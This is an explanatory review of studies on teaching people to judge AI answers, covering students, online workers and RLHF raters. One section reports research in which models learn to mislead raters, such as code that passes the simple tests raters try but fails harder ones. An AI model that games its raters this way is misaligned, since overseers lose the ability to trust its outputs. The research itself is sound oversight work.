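Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, and 20 of them are among its 60 answers to questions about fractions. The fractions group has a coverage of 20 ÷ 100, or 0.20, and an error ratio of 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. This ratio means the model gets one fractions question in three wrong, because it compares wrong answers with right answers, not with all answers.

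A pattern needs a reasonable score on both. "Complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also cover many right answers, and few people would know how to act on the warning.

The two measures translate into the detection and false alarm rates of a checker who relies on the lesson alone. If the test had 1,000 questions and she rejected every answer about fractions and accepted all the others, she would catch 20% of the errors and reject 40 of the 900 right answers, or about 4%. Coverage is therefore the highest detection rate that the lesson alone can produce. If she looks up the answers about fractions instead of rejecting them, she will check three for every error she finds.

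Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills from the curriculum. They counted a skill as worth teaching about if its error ratio was at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had one, which covered 11.2%. The researchers left out one skill with 0% accuracy, which might have been the easiest lesson if the zero reflected real failures and not a scoring problem.

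So lessons of this kind may become easier to learn but less useful as models improve. A GPT-4o user would have only one pattern to remember, but remembering it perfectly would alert her to only about one error in nine. Anthropic's Claude 3 models loosely fit this trend. Opus, the most capable, had four patterns, while Sonnet and Haiku had seven each.

Trainers could lower the threshold to find more patterns in a good model, and Stringham and colleagues think this may be necessary where errors are rare or dangerous. But at an error ratio of 0.05, a checker would have to look at 21 answers to find one error, which is tedious enough that they might well stop looking. Errors could also cluster in ways that curriculum labels don't capture, such as in long questions or ones with irrelevant details, so GPT-4o may have more patterns than the one found.

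Lessons also go out of date. Since GPT-4o had only one weak skill by this standard, at least four of the five lessons about GPT-3.5 would have been obsolete for anyone who switched to it. Staff who kept following them would have distrusted good answers. Both models are now several generations old, and an employer teaching failure patterns today would have to repeat the analysis after every major update.

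### Predicting an error without being able to correct it

The exam-question lessons may have failed partly because they described the model's failures poorly. Stringham and colleagues used several methods to describe failure patterns they already knew about, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each description matched the real pattern. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged more than 3.25. One of its descriptions of abstract algebra was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning," which could apply to half of an exam. Giving a language model the list of errors and asking what they had in common worked better, averaging close to 4 in several cases.

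The choice of outcome may matter as much. Mozannar and colleagues measured joint accuracy, meaning how often a person with AI help got the answer right. But someone can know that a model is weak at algebra and be even weaker at it herself. If the model gets two-thirds of the algebra questions right and she would get 40% right alone, a lesson that persuaded her not to use its answers would lower her score, even though the topic meets the 0.5 threshold.

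Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for a question, would not use it or were uncertain. They first tried six online workers, whose answers were mostly unreliable, and then recruited 20 doctoral students and friends. Each person judged 20 exam questions, took the lessons and judged the same 20 again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average improvement was large compared with the variation between people (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

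This result is weaker than it looks. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions a second time, and the test followed the lessons in the same session. The researchers also added five questions that matched none of the lessons. Participants were supposed to recognize that no lesson applied, which they couldn't have known before taking the lessons, and scores on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If these were five of the 20 questions, they alone would have raised the average by about 16 points, which could account for most of the improvement.

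Results for individual topics are more informative, because some of them got worse.

| Topic of the question | Correct predictions before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

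The lessons mentioned nearly all the topics on which people improved and none of those on which they got worse. People seem to have applied the lessons to related topics where they didn't hold. One lesson taught that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and participants apparently assumed the same of moral dilemmas, where the model often failed. They predicted 16 failures on those questions before the lessons and only three afterwards. Another lesson, about the model's weakness in calculation, probably made them doubt sound answers about statistics and machine learning.

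Transfer to new material did harm here, although trainers usually hope for it. Lessons about a model's strengths are particularly risky because a person who applies them too widely will stop checking answers that need checking.

Getting better at predicting where a model fails is still useful when the checker can look up the answer. A nurse who knows that AI summaries often contain wrong doses can check the patient's record instead of working out the right dose herself. People answering exam questions without reference books can't do this, so joint accuracy on such questions may understate how much the lessons could help at work.

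### A workshop for French schoolchildren

General lessons are meant to build habits that still work when the model changes. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with students aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The students learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if the answer was unsatisfactory.

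Two days later, the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. The workshop had not covered these problems. Each came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the students were not told this. The analysis compared 76 students who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
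| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

Students who took the workshop accepted fewer poor prompts than the other group, while the difference in how many good prompts they accepted could easily be chance. This suggests the workshop improved their judgement and didn't just make them more suspicious, but the evidence is thin. Their ability to tell good prompts from poor ones (d′) averaged 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

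The clearest change was that trained students asked follow-up questions about twice as often. They also seem to have become better at writing prompts. When untrained students replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they accepted it, but trained students' scores did not drop when they did the same.

The study tests transfer well in some respects, because the tasks were new and no one told the students that some prompts were faulty. But for every problem, an online questionnaire asked them whether to use the suggested prompt and whether the chatbot's answer was correct, a reminder that students don't get when doing homework at home. The two-day delay was also short, given how much of their phishing training the German office workers had lost within six months.

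The comparison between the groups is weaker than in a randomized trial. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and Clerc and colleagues did not measure the students' ability in science beforehand, so the workshop classes may simply have been better at it. About a quarter of the students who attended the workshop (27) were absent for the test, while students in the comparison group had to attend only once. If the absent students were less diligent than their classmates, the workshop group would have looked better even if the workshop had no effect. The researchers also excluded 19 students who did not finish all six problems.

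The study is mainly about asking good questions, which is only part of checking. A student can notice that a prompt lacks information without being able to tell a false answer from a true one, and the workshop did not teach students to verify facts in other sources. The final scores were modest, so students probably accepted many weak answers. But asking a follow-up question at least gives a user another chance to notice a problem.

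Students' final scores had almost no correlation with their opinions of AI or of their own ability to monitor their thinking, which is another reason not to judge such training by questionnaire.

### A few minutes of reading

Many organizations will be tempted to use training much shorter than a workshop. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school pupils in Estonia to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. One was a brief general introduction. The other also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes, and pupils spent about four minutes on it. The 36 pupils in the analysis then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer. Four of those answers were wrong.

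Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, so their detection rate was about 51% rather than 44%. They also ignored 36.8% of the right answers (the false alarm rate), compared with 19.1%. Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The d′ calculated from these averages was 0.37 for these pupils and 0.73 for the other group, so the lesson seems to have made pupils warier and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

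The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its data are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise. The researchers excluded five pupils for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds, which may have removed some careless pupils from that group alone.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, they picked it from the four other answers in 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

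Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin in which a short written warning that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced overreliance.

One plausible reason Chiang and Yin's warning worked is that it helped people decide which answers to doubt. The pupils in Estonia learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but they could tell which of the eight puzzles it had got wrong only by solving them. General calls for suspicion also don't help people decide which answers to doubt. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical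 did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin's review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), also describes specific information about where an AI fails as more promising than general warnings. Its main example is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which descriptions of an AI's failures helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. But the evidence is limited, and Mozannar and colleagues point out that the experiment used simulated AI systems with invented patterns of failure. Real patterns are messier, and someone has to discover them before users can be told about them.

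### Teaching people about their own ability

To decide whether to overrule an AI, people need some idea of how good they are at the task. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial on this with 249 online workers. The workers answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, each with four options. They answered on their own, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. They did a set of six questions, then four tutorial questions, then another set of six. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. About half the participants got feedback during the tutorial, including an explanation of why any wrong answer was incorrect. The others did the same four tutorial questions without feedback.

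After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right. Those whose first estimate was too high had tended to stick with their own wrong answers when the AI was right. After the tutorial, their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, and they handled disagreements with the AI somewhat better. Among people who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led this group to overestimate their own ability, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it.

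Luck could also explain these changes, and the published comparison cannot rule it out. Suppose someone who usually gets three or four questions right has a lucky round and gets five, but guesses that she got four. The researchers would classify her as underrating herself, and her score would probably fall next time with or without a tutorial. Someone with an unlucky first round would probably improve. The scores of both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%. Separating luck from harm would require a comparison with people who misjudged themselves in the same way but had no feedback, and the paper reports before-and-after changes only for those who had it. Across all participants, feedback made no significant difference to accuracy.

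One lesson could still plausibly help some people and harm others. In another study by Chiang and Yin, as He and colleagues describe it, lessons on machine learning reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task and made no difference to the rest. A capable person who becomes more suspicious can replace a wrong answer with a right one, which few of the pupils in Estonia could do.

People who know more about AI may not be better at judging their own performance with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users at every skill level overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew the most about AI overestimated the most. This suggests that employers should not choose people to check AI output by asking who feels confident with AI. The finding does not show that literacy lessons cause overconfidence,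 since people who know about AI differ from others in many ways.

### An exercise in finding the AI's mistakes

Two of the same researchers then had people look for an AI's errors, much as a programmer debugs software. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 online workers judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests. An AI gave its opinion and highlighted the words that had influenced it. After judging ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews, then judged ten more. In the exercise, they corrected misleading highlights, judged whether the AI's advice was right and learned immediately what they had missed.

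The exercise did not improve appropriate reliance. Accuracy fell from 67% before it to 63% afterwards. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before the exercise and 28% afterwards. A control group worked through the same eight reviews without corrections or feedback, and changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the decline could therefore be due to a harder second set of reviews, or to fatigue, since the session took about 51 minutes.

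The high share of AI mistakes in the exercise may have been part of the problem. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews in the main test, but the researchers designed the exercise so that it was right on only half. Participants already underestimated the AI, thinking it had been right on about six reviews in ten, and the exercise gave them no reason to raise that estimate. Switching fell most in the group that saw the AI's worst mistakes first, although the order made no statistically significant difference.

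Errors in practice material make people look harder, as they did in the spacecraft experiments, but people also judge from them how often the system fails. A trainer who includes many errors so that staff can learn from them should also tell staff how rare errors are in normal use. Otherwise, a claims handler who has spent a morning on summaries that are wrong half the time may go back to her desk and redo work that was fine.

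### Newer trials with the general public

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to teach people how language models work through an online game in which they act as one. Players predict the next word of a sentence, imitate model answers and choose between two responses according to what a human judge would reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes or learn to appeal to emotion. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the game or to a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason or steered them towards a particular hotel.

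The game reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%, with an interval from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Success rates fell for all three requests, including the donation to a real charity. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than video watchers did and less to the chatbot when it stated no reason. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players distinguished between the requests. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the drop across all three requests would also fit a general reluctance to do what a chatbot suggests. The test came straight after the game, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

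In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a lesson about when to use a chatbot at all. They showed a short animation or a set of images to some of a group of Australian adults without a university education. On a five-point scale, people who saw neither rated their intention to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems at 3.12, compared with 2.69 for those who saw the images and 2.42 for those who saw the animation. Intentions for lower-risk questions did not change, so the lesson seems to have made people more selective and not simply more reluctant. It was also easier to apply than most of the other lessons, because a person can recognize a risky question before the chatbot answers it. The trial measured only intentions, though, and someone with chest pain at two in the morning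 may find it harder to turn to a doctor than their questionnaire answers suggest.

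## Training and assisting people who rate model outputs

An annotator's mistake can affect more people than a chatbot user's, because AI developers use annotators' judgements to train their models. A user who acts on a wrong answer usually harms only herself or the people she works for.

Annotators, also called raters, typically read a question and two answers from a language model and pick the better one, or score a single answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The reward model picks up raters' blind spots along with their good judgement. If raters approve tidy-looking computer programs without running them, such programs will get high scores whether or not they work.

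### Models that learn to mislead raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn which errors raters miss. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then recruited people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. All practised on warm-up examples first and earned more for correct judgements.

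Training the model made raters approve more of its answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the share of wrong answers they approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. Raters usually tried only two or three simple inputs. The researchers imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

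*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and makes the story results less convincing. During training, the language model received extracts so short that about 87% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. Neither model had much information about which answers were true, so the training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

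The critics reran one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human ratings. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But Wen and colleagues' figures don't reliably show how large the problem is in ordinary training.

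### How developers prepare raters

Preparation usually begins with written guidelines that define a good answer and work through difficult cases. Candidates then take a qualification test. In calibration sessions, raters judge the same items separately, compare their scores and discuss disagreements until they apply the guidelines the same way. Once they start work, the developer mixes in hidden items with known answers, often called gold items, to see who is making mistakes.

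Research studies often use a lighter version of this training. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini model. The workers first took a short tutorial, which also explained why the task mattered, and then a quiz with immediate feedback, on which they had to answer every question correctly before starting. Passing such a quiz shows that people have understood the instructions, but not that they can find errors.

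### Lessons in recognizing machine-written text

Some of the clearest experiments on training raters concern a related skill, telling machine-written text from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), online workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had written them. One group of 390 workers had no training, and three other groups of 390 each had a different short lesson. The first lesson listed features to look for, such as repetition. The second had people judge three practice texts and then explained the right answers. The third used the same practice texts but paired each with a text from the other source.

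The researchers published accuracy, detection rates and the share of texts that people called human. Because about half the texts were machine-written, these figures can also be used to estimate false alarm rates and d′, which measures how well people tell the two kinds of text apart.

| Training | Accuracy | Machine texts detected | Human texts wrongly called machine-written | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
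| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Written instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Practice examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Paired examples | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 |

Untrained workers did no better than guessing. Both kinds of example raised detection by about 14 percentage points, but with paired examples much of this gain came from workers becoming more suspicious. Only the practice examples significantly improved overall accuracy, but the improvement was not significant within any one of the three kinds of text. The practice examples also raised the share of answers that workers called definite from 50% to 65%, so confidence grew much more than accuracy.

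In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used a model to choose the teaching examples. People had to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones written by paid workers who had only imagined a stay. A simple classifier got 86% right, partly by using patterns that people overlook. For example, invented reviews tend to name the city, while genuine ones mention particular places. The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to one of five tutorials or none. The tutorials contained written rules, ten example reviews with the telling words highlighted, or both.

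After a tutorial, people judged about 60% of new reviews correctly. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group given written rules and the group given randomly chosen examples. Examples chosen by algorithms to cover the classifier's most important patterns were no more effective than random ones. Nine in ten people who received both rules and algorithm-chosen examples called the tutorial useful, but that group's improvement was not statistically significant.

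Long experience with language models may help people detect machine-written text far more than a few minutes of training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who did not use language models for writing detected 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The five who often used them for writing or editing detected 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. These five judged 300 articles in total, including some that the researchers had altered to evade detection, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. The researchers never told them which articles they had misjudged.

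These results do not show that using language models teaches the skill. The researchers first noticed one very accurate person, then looked for four others with a similar background, and people who edit for a living may simply read more closely. Their accuracy could also drop sharply when the model changed. One of the five detected at least 87% of articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none when the researchers had made o1-pro's text sound more human.

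Recognizing machine writing is also different from finding mistakes in it. The heavy users relied mostly on words that models overuse, such as "crucial," and on formulaic sentences. Annotators already know that a model wrote the answer, and overused words don't help them judge whether a date is wrong. None of these studies tested whether learning to recognize machine-written text made people better at catching its errors.

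### Critiques written by another model

OpenAI tried a different approach, having a model point out possible flaws while the rater works. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. These critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Some were natural mistakes by models or human writers, and others were in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to leave out flaws they had the knowledge to detect.

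*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) extended the method to code with a model called CriticGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. The inserted bugs made ranking easier because the contractors knew of at least one serious problem that a good critique should mention.

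CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT reported more invented or trivial problems than unassisted people did, but fewer than CriticGPT alone, so their editing removed some of its false claims. When the researchers made CriticGPT list more problems, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. All the code in the main evaluation contained a known bug, so the study does not show how often a critique would lead a rater to reject sound code.

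The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. Comparing these two figures can overstate the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only the answers it flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, it would have helped people find serious problems in 6% of the total, the same share that a second rater marked down without critiques. If it flagged half, the share would be 12%.

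### Showing raters evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared several ways of assisting their fact-checkers. They built an AI system that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual fact-checkers judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the fact-checkers. The researchers gave separate groups of fact-checkers different parts of the system's output for these 280 sentences.

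| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Showing everything helped raters most when the system was right, but it also led them to abandon many correct judgements when the system was wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped when the system was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The researchers offered some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this did not stop them from overrelying on the verdicts.

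Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same danger in a wider range of tasks. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI models and plans that might be unsafe. Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification, in random order and without confidence scores. For others, Google's Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about. Three people rated each item, and the researchers used their most common answer.

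Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But when Sonnet's answer was wrong, raters who saw the list were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. With Gemini's help, the corresponding figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters who saw Sonnet's list corrected about 220 fewer of its errors than unassisted raters did, and gave about 190 more right answers on items that Sonnet also got right.

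This trade-off is a concern for developers even if the total score stays the same, because training can discourage the model errors that raters correct, while raters who repeat those errors help reinforce them. Assistance also made raters less likely to recognize unsafe plans and more likely to accept safe ones. They judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, but 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

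Offering alternatives did not prevent overreliance. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in a test of emotional understanding. The weakness of the smaller questions was that Gemini had already answered 96% of those about world cultures, so most raters were reviewing its work rather than contributing their own.

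Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the comparisons do not establish that assistance caused all of the decline. The assistants also could not search the web, while the models used for comparison could on some of the factual tasks. This may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 percentage points with the list.

### Practice compared with assistance

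The Google DeepMind study also allows a rough comparison of practice and assistance on the same 280 sentences. Unassisted raters scored 67.3% in one round and 74.1% in a later one, by which time many had more fact-checking experience. This gain of 6.8 points is about the same as the 6.0 points that search results and quotations added in the earlier round.

The search results and quotations no longer measurably helped practised raters. When these raters saw the system's full output, including its verdict and confidence, their accuracy fell to 70.0%, significantly below their unassisted score. An aid that helps new raters may therefore become useless or harmful as they improve, so developers would have to keep testing it.

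The gain from practice is less certain than the gain from assistance, because the researchers randomly assigned only assistance. Weaker raters may have lost interest and left before the later round, which would have raised the average even if nobody had learned anything. By contrast, the assisted and unassisted groups in the earlier round worked at the same time and came from the same pool.

In the hotel review task, live assistance helped more than a short tutorial. Lai and colleagues gave another 480 people the combined tutorial, then highlighted informative words for some of them as they judged new reviews. Accuracy was about 60% without highlights and about 70% when words were coloured to show which answer they supported. Lai and colleagues note that an earlier experiment without these tutorials found a similar benefit from live assistance, so the tutorial may have added little. Ten practice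 reviews are also far less training than the Google DeepMind raters may have had by the later round.

Developers can also choose which items people rate. When Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and the majority vote of unassisted people on the other 280, accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters had search results and quotations, although some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for dividing the work in each combination, chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the AI or the raters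 alone, whichever was better. Dividing the work helps only when the model's confidence is a good guide to where it is wrong, which is not the case on many tasks.

### Learning from items with known answers

Rating model outputs is better suited to training people with feedback than most oversight work is. It consists of many short, separate judgements, so a developer can mix in test items with known answers without changing the job. Raters can then learn within minutes that they missed an error or rejected a good answer. The developer can also prevent planted errors from doing harm by leaving the ratings of test items out of the model's training data.

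A developer can also use hidden items to measure detection and false alarms. Suppose a rater judges 14 items an hour, about the pace in the Google DeepMind study, and works 20 hours a week. If one item in ten is hidden and half of the hidden items are wrong, she will see about 56 known errors in four weeks, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about 13 percentage points. For a team of 20, the margin for the average shrinks to about three points if their mistakes are largely independent. The developer could randomly assign half of a larger team to a new course and learn within a month or two whether it had a worthwhile effect.

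Because raters don't know which items are hidden tests, their results also show whether they apply their training without being prompted, although their job still requires them to look for faults. None of the experiments above tested whether months of such feedback make raters more accurate, and developers are in a good position to test this.

Gold items have to be right, so they take a lot of work to produce. For the Google DeepMind study, three specially trained people judged each sentence, and the researchers used the majority answer. They discarded a sentence if any of the three thought it did not need checking. This kind of selection can leave unusually clear cases, so raters may score better on hidden items than on the rest of their work. Seeded errors can also be unrepresentative. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average,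 than natural bugs that raters had already caught.

Gold items also go out of date. If a model learns to avoid the errors that raters catch and to make ones they miss, last year's gold items will contain mostly the old errors. A rater could score perfectly on them while approving outputs that contain the new errors. Developers therefore need to keep adding errors from current models. Someone has to find those errors first, perhaps with more time or better tools than ordinary raters have.

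### When nobody knows the right answer

When the correct answer isn't known, developers often rely on agreement between raters, but raters can agree on a mistake. In the Google DeepMind study, taking the majority vote of five or six raters improved accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, or to 84.7% according to the paper's appendix. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tend to misjudge the same sentences. Calibration sessions could make this worse if they teach everyone the same misconception. Clark and colleagues found that the kinds of training with higher agreement between raters did not produce higher accuracy.

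Assistance from a model can also create misleading agreement among raters. If ten raters accept the same wrong verdict from the model, their agreement looks like strong evidence, although it all comes from one source. A developer can guard against this by having some raters judge each item without help and investigating when the two groups disagree, though the disagreement would not show which group was right.

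Another option is to make part of the answer checkable. A rater who can't tell whether a long program is correct may be able to run it on difficult inputs, and one who doesn't know a medical fact can read the source an answer cites. For training and evaluation, developers can also insert errors into answers they believe are correct, as OpenAI did. They then know of at least one error in each answer, though there may be others nobody has noticed.

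Some questions have no answer that an expert could supply in advance. Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as a possible example. When a developer wants to know which of two replies people prefer, scoring raters against a reference answer would only teach them to repeat the developer's opinion. Many replies raise questions of both accuracy and preference. A rater comparing two answers about a divorce can be wrong about the filing deadline in one of them, but not about which answer she would rather receive. If developers asked for separate ratings, they could train and test her on accuracy without trying to correct her preference.

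## Warnings, highlights and explanations shown beside AI advice

A developer can test its annotators with hidden items and drop any aid that makes them worse at checking, but someone who asks a chatbot about a contract gets only the aids that the interface's designers put beside the answer, such as a warning that the system makes mistakes, a paragraph of reasoning or a few links. Unlike a training course, these aids reach every user at the moment of checking. However, a warning that looks the same beside every answer may only make people follow the AI less often, whether or not it is right. The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested on physicians at least rated each recommendation separately.

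### A disclaimer, coloured words and an unstated answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three aids in a randomized experiment with 400 online workers. Each worker answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered without help, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and randomly chose which a worker received.

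One group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack the full context. In the third group's advice, words were red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group had to work out the recommendation themselves, because the advice either argued for an answer without stating it or left out the last step of a calculation.

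The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a worker's first answer. In the jar task, advice counts as right if it was closer to the truth than the worker's own estimate, and as followed if the worker moved more than halfway towards it. The ratio, which is the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, is the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the published rates.

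| Task | Aid | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | None | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Logic | Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Logic | Coloured words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Logic | Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| Jars | None | 80% | 39% | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Jars | Disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| Jars | Coloured words | 80% | 42% | 1.37 | 0.64 |
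| Jars | Unstated answer | 45% | 55% | 1.01 | 0.00 |

On the logic questions, people rejected more wrong advice with each of the three aids. Those who saw coloured words or an unstated answer also followed less of the right advice, although either drop could be due to chance. Following less advice overall can raise the researchers' ratio even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the group with coloured words had been exactly as good at this as the group without an aid, but had followed only 52% of the right advice, its ratio would still have risen from 1.17 to 1.25.

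Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). The researchers scored the jar task in three ways, which brought the number of such comparisons to twelve, so this result could easily be luck. If the effect is real, the disclaimer may have prompted people to look at the question again. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may not last, since people learn to ignore a message that never changes. Workers in the study saw the disclaimer only four times, far less often than the forty times a day an office worker might see it.

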